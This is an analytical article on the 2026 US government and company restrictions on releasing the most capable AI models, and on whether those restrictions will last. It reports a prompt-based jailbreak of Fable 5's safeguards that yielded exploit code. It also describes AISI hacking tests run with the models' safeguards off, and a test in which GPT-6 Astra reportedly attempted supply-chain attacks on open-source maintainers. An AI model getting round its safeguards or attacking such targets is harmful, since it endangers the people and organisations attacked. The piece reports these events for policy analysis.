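# Will the 2026 limits on releasing the most capable AI models last or be reversed?

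## What has been restricted since April 2026, by whom and on what authority

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months as more capable ones appear. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, the US companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models.

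Since April 2026, developers have often released the strongest US models to a short list of approved users before anyone else could buy them. Sometimes the developer chose to do this, and sometimes the US government asked for it. In June, the government ordered one company to cut off foreign users of two models it had released three days earlier. A release restriction is any limit on who may use a finished model, or when, whoever sets it. The 2026 restrictions have four different bases: a company's freedom to choose its customers, a government request without legal backing, an export regulation written for other goods, and a presidential order that expressly creates no licensing power.

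Whether a model can be restricted after release depends on how users get access to it. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models to themselves and sell hosted access, meaning that the model runs on machines the developer controls and customers receive only its answers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can still do after release, such as watching for abuse, cutting off a customer, repairing a safeguard or retiring the model. A developer can do none of this to a copy of the weights that someone else holds. Every restriction described below concerns a hosted model, and Anthropic could withdraw one of these models worldwide in about a day because it was hosted.

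Trusted access means release only to users whom the developer or a government has vetted. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, for example, developers who verify themselves get more useful help with security work while safeguards against misuse stay in place, Neowin reported. Staged release means release to a small group first and to wider groups later. The two often go together, because the first group usually consists of vetted users. But a staged release is a step toward general availability, when any ordinary customer can use the model, whereas trusted access may stay limited to vetted users.

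Developers can still use their own models when release is restricted, so restrictions tend to widen the internal gap, the difference in capability between the models a developer uses itself and those the public can use. Restrictions can also shorten the public lead, the time by which generally available US models are ahead of the best models available from elsewhere. A developer may also hold a model back as part of what the companies call pacing, deliberately slowing frontier development or release so that safety work can keep up.

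### Anthropic's partner list and the June order

Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept the model off general sale because of its marked hacking ability. It gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, a select group of companies and agencies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the partners were to use the model to fix weaknesses in their own systems and browsers. Anthropic needed no legal authority to limit access, since a company may decline to sell its product.

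OpenAI also restricted access, but it let in more users. Neowin described the company as taking "the opposite approach" by opening its security tools to thousands of developers. That is fair about the numbers but overstates the difference in kind, because OpenAI also vetted its users and limited the preview of its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure.

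On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and can place new duties on private companies only under a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. Just Security pointed out that this order invokes no statute that would support compulsory licensing of AI models. Its main provisions on AI developers are therefore voluntary.

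Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The group included the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the military's signals-intelligence and cyber agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which looks after civilian cyber defences. The NSA's director makes the designation after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and the president's science adviser. Only cyber ability counts, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at attacking software would fall outside the definition.

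The agencies were also to design a voluntary framework with the developers. It lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold, give the government early access if it does, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get the model first.

Under the order, developers can give the government access to a model "for a period of up to 30 days" before its planned release "to other trusted partners". The government's window therefore closes before the vetted customers receive the model, and the public gets it later still. Press accounts differ on this timing. Chatham House describes 30 days of testing before general release (reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying), while *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) refers to up to thirty days "before release". The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage may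 last. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer, partners had the model to themselves for 13 days. If the government used its full 30 days and the partner stage again lasted 13, ordinary customers would wait 43 days from the day the government first got access. The wait could be much shorter, because 30 days is a maximum.

Other parts of the order are meant to widen access. Section 2 directs CISA to help state and local authorities and critical infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, obtain cyber-defence tools. These can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The vetted list was therefore meant to get the models to defenders early as well as to keep them from attackers.

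Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", including for the "development, publication, release, or distribution of new AI models". The disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves any authority that other laws already give to federal departments. The Center for American Progress calls the administration's later actions "a stark contradiction" of the order, and they do fit poorly with its spirit. But the order's text did not remove the existing export power that the Commerce Department used ten days later. Section 5 also rules out any right that a private party could enforce in court, so a developer whose model the agencies kept for 50 days could not sue under the order.

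### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards. These were chiefly classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like harmful hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Anthropic received a letter from the US government at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, describes an order to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic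 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

Export controls let a government require a licence before certain goods or technologies go abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them under the Export Administration Regulations. The bureau keeps lists of controlled items, but it can act faster by notifying a single company, in a confidential "is informed" letter, that a particular kind of transaction now requires a licence. Bloomberg published the Commerce letter on 16 June, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter.

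The directive applied to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" doctrine. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An Anthropic engineer in California who counted as a foreign national was therefore in the same position as a customer in Toronto.

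Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including the American customers the order did not target, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Records of users' nationality would not have solved the problem either. According to Greenberg Traurig's note, many companies had built Anthropic's models into internal tools and automated agents, so a foreign employee's request might reach a model without the employee logging in to it.

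Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in making them look weak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon used prompts to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. The company also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Even so, a bypass that yields something harmless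 can be a sign that a more harmful one is possible, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak (a technique for getting around safeguards) that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities.

The legal basis was weak in places. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreign nationals of every country. Commerce also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The harder problem is that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not count as release, and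 it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

Commerce could reply that access leaks the technology through distillation, in which someone puts enormous numbers of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay counters that people can also reconstruct ordinary software's source code, with difficulty, from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude that version from the definition of a deemed export. The directive's legal basis was therefore strongest for foreign employees who handled the weights directly and weakest for the millions of customers who only typed questions. Commerce could have tried to put the models on its published control lists, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule containing the category that would have covered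 model weights. A lawsuit filed in Washington on 23 June challenged the directive along these lines.

The government began easing the restrictions three days later, on 26 June, when it approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it had gone offline. It returned first on Anthropic's website and developer platform, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Until 7 July, subscribers on most paid plans could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it; after that they had to buy credits. The model now has a new classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but, as Anthropic admits, interrupts more harmless coding work than before.

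Mythos 5 returned on different terms. Anthropic restored it for the approved US organisations and said it would "coordinate with the government" on restoring access for the other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. Anthropic had chosen those partners itself in April. It also committed to giving government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic describes these commitments as a mix of existing practice and new offers, and does not call them conditions of the reversal.

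### GPT-5.6 and the customers Washington approved

OpenAI was about to release its new GPT-5.6 series when the US government asked it to limit the launch. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that chief executive Sam Altman told staff on 24 June that officials wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners. He said the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The request grew out of talks with the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Stan, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

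OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, confirms the request but describes the government's part more mildly, saying that OpenAI had "shared" its partners' participation with officials. Sharing a list is very different from submitting it for approval. Altman's remark to staff is more specific, and OpenAI had reason to use soft words in public while it was negotiating. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI says powerful new model to launch publicly on July 9* reports that all the partners were in the United States.

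No legal instrument required the restrictions. The voluntary framework did not yet exist, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) places the launch after the order but before the rules it called for. The model had also not reached the "critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, found bugs and some of the parts of an attack but did not assemble a complete one by itself. OpenAI said that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default" and that it was complying because this was the surest path to a broad release within weeks. It may also have complied because its main rival had just lost two models overnight, and nothing in the episode shows which motive led to the decision.

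OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview opened. The day before, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes the series as the first US frontier model cleared for release through a government access process. The preview had not included ChatGPT, but from 9 July anyone could use GPT-5.6 there, in OpenAI's coding tool Codex or through its programming interface for developers. In ChatGPT, the strongest version required at least a Plus subscription (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here*, 2026).

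### A framework that nobody outside has read

The government remained interested in customer lists after the GPT-5.6 preview ended. On 17 July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was now dictating which companies could use new frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report as saying that the partner lists of Project Glasswing and of Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, now required approval under a government programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary. Two unnamed sources are weak evidence, but their account agrees with what Anthropic had already published about Mythos 5 and with what Altman had told his staff.

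Critics call the result de facto licensing, meaning that the government controls releases as if they needed a licence, although no law requires one. The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to such a system, though no single step created it. In its view, the June directive turned every later request into an implied threat. That is plausible but hard to test, because a company would agree to a request whether it feared punishment or wanted good relations with Washington, and outsiders would see the same limited preview in either case.

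The framework itself was ready on time. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August and gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, adds that the test benchmarks and the thresholds are classified. The framework document is not classified, yet the White House did not release it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, went through what remained unanswered. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are one critic's view and not two.)

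Most of what outsiders know comes from the order, which sets out the framework's purpose, the agencies in charge, the maximum of 30 days and the joint selection of partners. Outsiders can't tell from the order alone which models meet the threshold, what criteria officials use to accept or refuse a partner, or how long the partner stage should last. The order also has no provision for what happens if the testers dislike what they find, which would be the central clause of a licensing law. It has no separate rule for open-weight models either, although a trial period with a few trusted partners makes little sense for a model whose weights anyone will soon be able to download.

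Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's next major model, gives at least a partial answer. It is dated 3 September, a month after the White House finished the framework, and includes evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute. One foreign government had therefore tested a leading US model by then, but this doesn't show whether it needed Washington's permission.

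### The autumn models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages from 3 September. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that it was the company's first model to cross the "critical" cyber threshold, which GPT-5.6 had stayed below. A limited set of organisations in the Daybreak Access programme got it first. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised the model to paying ChatGPT users and software developers "in the coming days", but reserved its most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

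Even a short delay annoyed paying customers. Altman apologised for a "messy" rollout, and OpenAI offered subscribers a reset of their usage limits as compensation (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*). By 4 September the model was reaching Business customers and subscribers to the $100 and $200 a month Pro plans (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*).

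Astra is the stronger model, yet it reached its first ordinary subscribers in one day, while GPT-5.6 waited 13 days for general availability. This is partly because OpenAI had changed what it restricted. In June it held back the whole GPT-5.6 series, but in September it held back only Astra's most dangerous abilities and sold the rest. The framework may also explain some of the difference. In June the vetting took place in public view, after the launch announcement. Under the framework, the government can have its 30 days with a model before any partner sees it, and the public count of days starts only when partners get access. Astra's one-day wait could therefore have followed a month of review that nobody outside saw. If the July report about partner lists still held in September, officials had also approved the first organisations to receive Astra.

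Anthropic again offered one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). Fable 5.2 became generally available on 9 November with strong cyber and biology safeguards, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are also on public release. At least one outside body has tested GPT-6.2 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 1 December that its tests, run with the safeguards off, supported OpenAI's "critical" cyber rating for the model. Release dates alone don't show how far the US framework shaped any of these later launches.

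The table counts days from the first restricted access to general availability. It leaves out any time the government had a model before the partners did.

| Model | Who restricted it | Instrument | Days to general availability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Its own partner list, Project Glasswing (April) | No general release | Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class, went on sale on 9 June |
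| Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Export-control directive of 12 June | 0 at launch; then 19 days offline | Back on 1 July with a stricter classifier |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, then the Commerce Department | Partner list, then the same directive | No general release | Some US organisations from 26 June; others in coordination with the government |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Request without legal force | 13 (26 June to 9 July) | Generally available |
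| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Staged release through Daybreak Access | 1 to Pro and Business users; other paid plans followed | On general sale, without its strongest cyber capabilities |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nobody | None beyond built-in safeguards | 0 (9 November) | Generally available |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Application by cyber and biomedical organisations | No general release | Open to approved applicants |

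In December 2026, an ordinary customer can buy a version of every leading US model, but access to those models with their cyber safeguards loosened is still restricted. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved organisations, and OpenAI has limited Astra's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers since September. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are no longer in force, but Commerce could use the same regulation again.

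## The case that the restrictions will last

In late June, Claude Fable 5 was still offline and only approved partners could use GPT-5.6. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, described a regime in which the White House decided case by case, without published criteria, who could use which frontier model and when. He thought this was a terrible policy but wrote that it looked "here to stay".

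The case for his forecast rests on the models' growing hacking ability, on how government agencies behave once they have a new task, and on public opinion.

### Every new model crosses the line

The argument from ability assumes that controls begin when a model reaches a certain level of ability, and that each new frontier model is at least as capable as the one before. If both assumptions hold, then once one model reaches that level, every later frontier model will too, and the government will always have a reason to step in.

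The US government's actions in June fit the first premise. Mowshowitz quotes an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the government intervened over GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that it was now doing the same with all models of that calibre. Executive Order 14409 likewise bases its threshold on cyber ability.

That threshold is classified, so outsiders can't compare the models with it. The best public substitute is a series of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported results for The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude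 Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit.

AISI's simulation The Last Ones was an easy target. AISI had planted a way in, nobody was defending the network, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI then built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted way in. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches each machine for signs of attack. The models started on a computer connected to this network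 but had no login for it. They had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research section, which would give them control of its Windows machines. AISI gave them no guidance beyond this goal.

In a simulated UK cyber test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the models the government had asked OpenAI to hold back in June, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the simulation to hold "for a lot longer".

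The cost of the April attacks is less certain, because AISI published no price for them. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, estimated $12,500 per attempt by Mythos Preview. That figure is a ceiling, because he charged the whole 100-million-token budget at $125 per million, the price of tokens the model writes, while tokens it reads cost only $25 per million. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, estimated a few hundred dollars. He took the price of about $85 for a run of the same size by Opus 4.6, from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and multiplied it by five because Mythos Preview's list price was five times as high. Since only three attempts in ten worked, each success in April would have cost roughly $1,400 by Crosley's estimate. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the median success against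 a much better protected network cost $168.

The second premise, that later models will be at least as capable, also has support. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI regards hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. Customers pay for these abilities, so a developer can't easily stay below the threshold by leaving out hacking ability. Progress has also been fast. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber ability was doubling every eight months. In February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. If officials measured ability in the same way and doubled their threshold, models improving at the February rate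 would pass the new threshold in less than five months.

These results do not show that Astra could break into a real company for $168. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an attack. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations now depend on cloud services. But Zorz notes that better tools, a larger budget or a person guiding the attack might have improved the models' results.

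Reported real attacks are less sophisticated than those in the tests. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access, whereas the Astra models in the simulation did original security research and built their own tools. The tests are therefore good evidence that models keep getting better at hacking, but much weaker evidence of how much damage an unrestricted release would do.

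Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that a model over the line can't go on general sale, which the autumn releases contradict. OpenAI calls a model's cyber ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra reached that level and got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability. OpenAI still began selling it to ordinary subscribers a day after the first partners got it. In November the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra with the same "Critical" rating. OpenAI could sell these models because safeguards restricted their most dangerous abilities to vetted users.

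Officials can also raise the threshold, since the order doesn't fix its level. They had room to raise it in September. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports tests on real software and hardware, found that the model solved 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

Whether officials would raise the threshold depends on what they think it is for. If it marks the point at which a model can do serious harm, they have little reason to move it, because a network that Mythos Preview could break into in April is no safer now that Astra is stronger. If it marks how much a new model adds to the tools attackers already have, they would have to raise it often. Crosley reports that by July AISI had counted four publicly released models with private weights that had finished The Last Ones, the best of them in 6 or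 7 of 10 attempts. By then, holding back another model because it could do the same would have protected very little.

The models' abilities are therefore a stronger reason to expect lasting limits on versions with loosened safeguards, such as Mythos 5.2, than to expect that ordinary customers will keep waiting for new models. But general sale depends on the safeguards holding. In June, a report that researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards was enough for the government to act against the model, which was already on sale. AISI's tests give officials a measure of what Astra could do if its safeguards failed completely.

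### Powers that agencies have learned to use

Controlling releases requires testers, classified benchmarks, contacts at the companies and officials to run the process. The argument is that once governments have built such a system, they rarely give up the power it provides, because keeping it costs little and the people who run it will defend it. Some older controls on technology lasted for decades.

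The White House began influencing releases before it had a formal process for doing so. In the spring it asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos Preview, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The White House worried that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both new customers and the government. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a release and no set thresholds for doing so. He predicted that the decision "won't be the last". The June directive, the request over GPT-5.6 and the August framework all followed within about three months.

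Mowshowitz argues that the executive order resulted from official alarm about the models, and that the White House would have intervened even without it. If so, revoking the order would not end the practice. He also thinks the first few weeks of delay are mostly "free", because companies need that time for other preparations anyway, though longer delays would start to hurt. Companies would have little reason to fight a process that does them so little harm.

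In June he also expected a more formal process within months, and the framework was ready by 3 August. He assumed that early access would go almost entirely to Americans, and every GPT-5.6 partner was in the United States. His main prediction, that all models at Mythos's level would need similar approval, is harder to check because the government can now act before a company announces anything.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes a change that could make the process harder to undo. It calls this "securitisation", a term from security studies. Officials come to treat an issue as a threat so urgent that it justifies exceptional measures, and a small group then makes the decisions without the usual debate and disclosure. For example, because the threshold is classified, a company or member of the public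 who thinks it is too low can't show that it is. RUSI also notes that Britain's testing institute now has "security" in its name, that its American counterpart's mandate centres on national security, and that some independent evaluators have shifted their work towards security.

The companies may not resist hard either. RUSI notes that giving the government early access can help a developer win public contracts and keep competitors out, and that being named a trusted partner may be worth more than staying outside. Each company also negotiates alone, because the industry has no common standard for access to defend.

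Restricting early is also an old idea inside the companies. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. RUSI recalls that Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, expected such technology to be usable for propaganda within a year or two and said that OpenAI was "trying to get ahead of this". People who think this way don't see the absence of a disaster as a reason to lift a restriction, because its purpose was to act before one happened. Their reasoning is stronger for open-weight models, which nobody can take back, than for hosted models like Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew within about a day. Even so, withdrawing a model doesn't undo an attack already carried out with it.

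The record since April only partly supports the argument from habit. The government kept its testing process but dropped individual restrictions quickly. It lifted the June directive after 18 days, and GPT-5.6 went on general sale after 13 days. Even after the spring request over Mythos Preview, the model's user list did not stay fixed for long, since Anthropic announced wider access on 2 June. Government testers would still have work if they approved every model on the day they received it, so their jobs don't depend on delaying releases.

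This administration has also given up a power over AI before, when it rescinded the Biden-era export rule on model weights. The framework would be at least as easy to drop, because it is voluntary and rests on an order that any president can revoke. Officials have had only about eight months to get used to it, and they have not yet had to defend it against a new president or against companies that refused to accept a long delay. The government's early access to new models seems likely to outlast most of the other measures, because it places little burden on companies and gives officials information they want. It is less clear that officials will keep approving lists of customers, which takes more work and creates more opposition.

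### What the public wants

A policy can survive bad design if voters like what it seems to do. Americans are uneasy about AI, and many think it is developing too fast. By the spring this unease had reached state politics. Maine's legislators passed what would have been the country's first moratorium on data centres, the large computing sites that AI runs on, but the governor vetoed it, according to a Transformer briefing that also quotes the writer Brian Merchant on a "groundswell of anger at AI".

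Given this mood, a supporter of the forecast can argue that lifting the restrictions is politically risky. Few voters would thank an official for getting them a new model two weeks sooner, but many would blame that official if someone used the model to shut down a hospital's computers. Voters could react this way without knowing anything about covered frontier models, as long as they dislike rapid AI development and remember who loosened the rules. The argument applies to both parties, and AI was a newly prominent issue in the November midterm elections.

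But the restrictions do little to address this unease. They mainly affect release, whereas a moratorium on data centres would limit the computing power behind AI development. Mowshowitz and Andrew Curran, a commentator he quotes, both argued in June that OpenAI would keep building its next models at the same pace while the public waited for GPT-5.6. If they are right, voters who want slower development get little of it from this policy. People who fear for human survival may worry that machines will escape human control or help make a biological weapon, but the order's threshold is based only on cyber ability.

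A person could think AI is moving too fast and still not want the White House to decide which companies get the best models. The people who followed the issue most closely in June reacted in much this way. Mowshowitz, who had long called for rules on frontier models, wrote that he had not seen "even a single person" defend the new policy. Hashim, who doesn't want companies to make such decisions alone, called the spring intervention an extremely poor solution and wanted clear rules instead. Two writers don't represent the public, but they show that people can support government control without supporting this form of it. People who want AI to slow down might be just as satisfied with a law that slowed the training of new models, even if the White House stopped reviewing customer lists.

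## The case that economic and strategic pressure will undo them

Voters who are uneasy about AI have little direct say in who gets a new model, while some people who dislike the restrictions can call President Trump directly. They include Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk of the AI company xAI, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until late March 2026 and still advises Trump. In May their calls reportedly stopped an executive order hours before Trump was due to sign it.

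The forecast that the restrictions will be undone also draws on the government's stated policy of beating China in AI by regulating lightly. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, as The Economist reports in *Donald Trump's AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*. Even when Trump signed the June order, the White House said that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to O'Brien (2026) in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*. A company that wants to sell an American model can cite this policy against officials who want to hold it back.

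### Dean Ball's argument

Dean Ball made the fullest economic case in an essay of 26 June, "35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do", which the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published as *What Should Be Done* (2026). Ball had been the main staff author of Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 and was a senior fellow at the foundation when he wrote the essay. He had already announced in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that he would join OpenAI on 6 July as Head of Strategic Futures, a policy role, and stay on at the foundation as a nonresident fellow. The government was then holding back OpenAI's newest model. Ball says that OpenAI has no control over what he publishes, though he also doesn't expect to differ starkly from its leaders.

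Ball's argument starts with the lack of rules. The June order was voluntary on paper, but he argued that in practice it had created an involuntary approval system. By his account, nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a developer had to do to pass. Mowshowitz summarises the next steps of the argument in *The Once And Future Fable #5*: the White House would refuse approval by default until it had rules, and it had sidelined the people who understood AI well enough to write them.

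A release delay of unknown length hurts AI developers' finances. A developer spends an enormous amount on training a frontier model and, according to Ball, earns back a significant part of it in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. He wrote that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" in which a developer can recover its costs (quoted in Willison, 2026).

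Data centres depend on sales too, because companies are building them on the assumption that they can sell AI to almost the whole world. Ball thought nobody would spend $100 billion on one to "serve frontier models to whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access". SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* reports that he also expected the damage to spread to nuclear power, natural gas and batteries, because American plans for them depend on demand from AI. He expected the government's approach to break the industry within three to six months. He proposed releasing the models widely, with overly cautious safeguards at first, and adjusting the safeguards with experience.

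Ball argued that the policy should change, but harmful policies can last for years. His argument supports a forecast of reversal only if the harm becomes bad enough to make the White House back down. Mowshowitz thought it would, and expected officials to let the models through "after some delay" because refusing would be too painful. Both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general sale by 9 July. The blanket restrictions Ball described ended within two weeks, so his prediction about three to six months was never tested.

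His economic argument is much stronger against long delays than short ones. If "a few months" means 90 days, GPT-5.6's 13-day preview used up about a seventh of the profitable period. A 30-day government review would use up a third, or less if the company needed some of that time for its own preparations. The profitable period ends when somebody releases a better model. If every US developer has to wait equally long, better American models also arrive later, and a delayed company loses business mainly to foreign competitors, especially Chinese ones. A restriction on one company, like the June directive against Anthropic, hurts it much more because its American rivals can keep selling.

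### Warnings from Trump's own side

Sacks made the strategic argument in late June, writing on X that Trump had been right a year earlier to say that America would win the AI race by being pro-innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he added. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* treats his post as part of a public split in the pro-AI movement over whether national security should come before staying ahead of China. The Economist notes that Sacks had at first defended the administration's treatment of Mythos.

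Investors and executives were also divided. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the restrictions were "hugely bearish", because investors might value AI companies less if the government could delay their best products. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, called the government's involvement "actually super important" and wanted officials to balance safety and access better.

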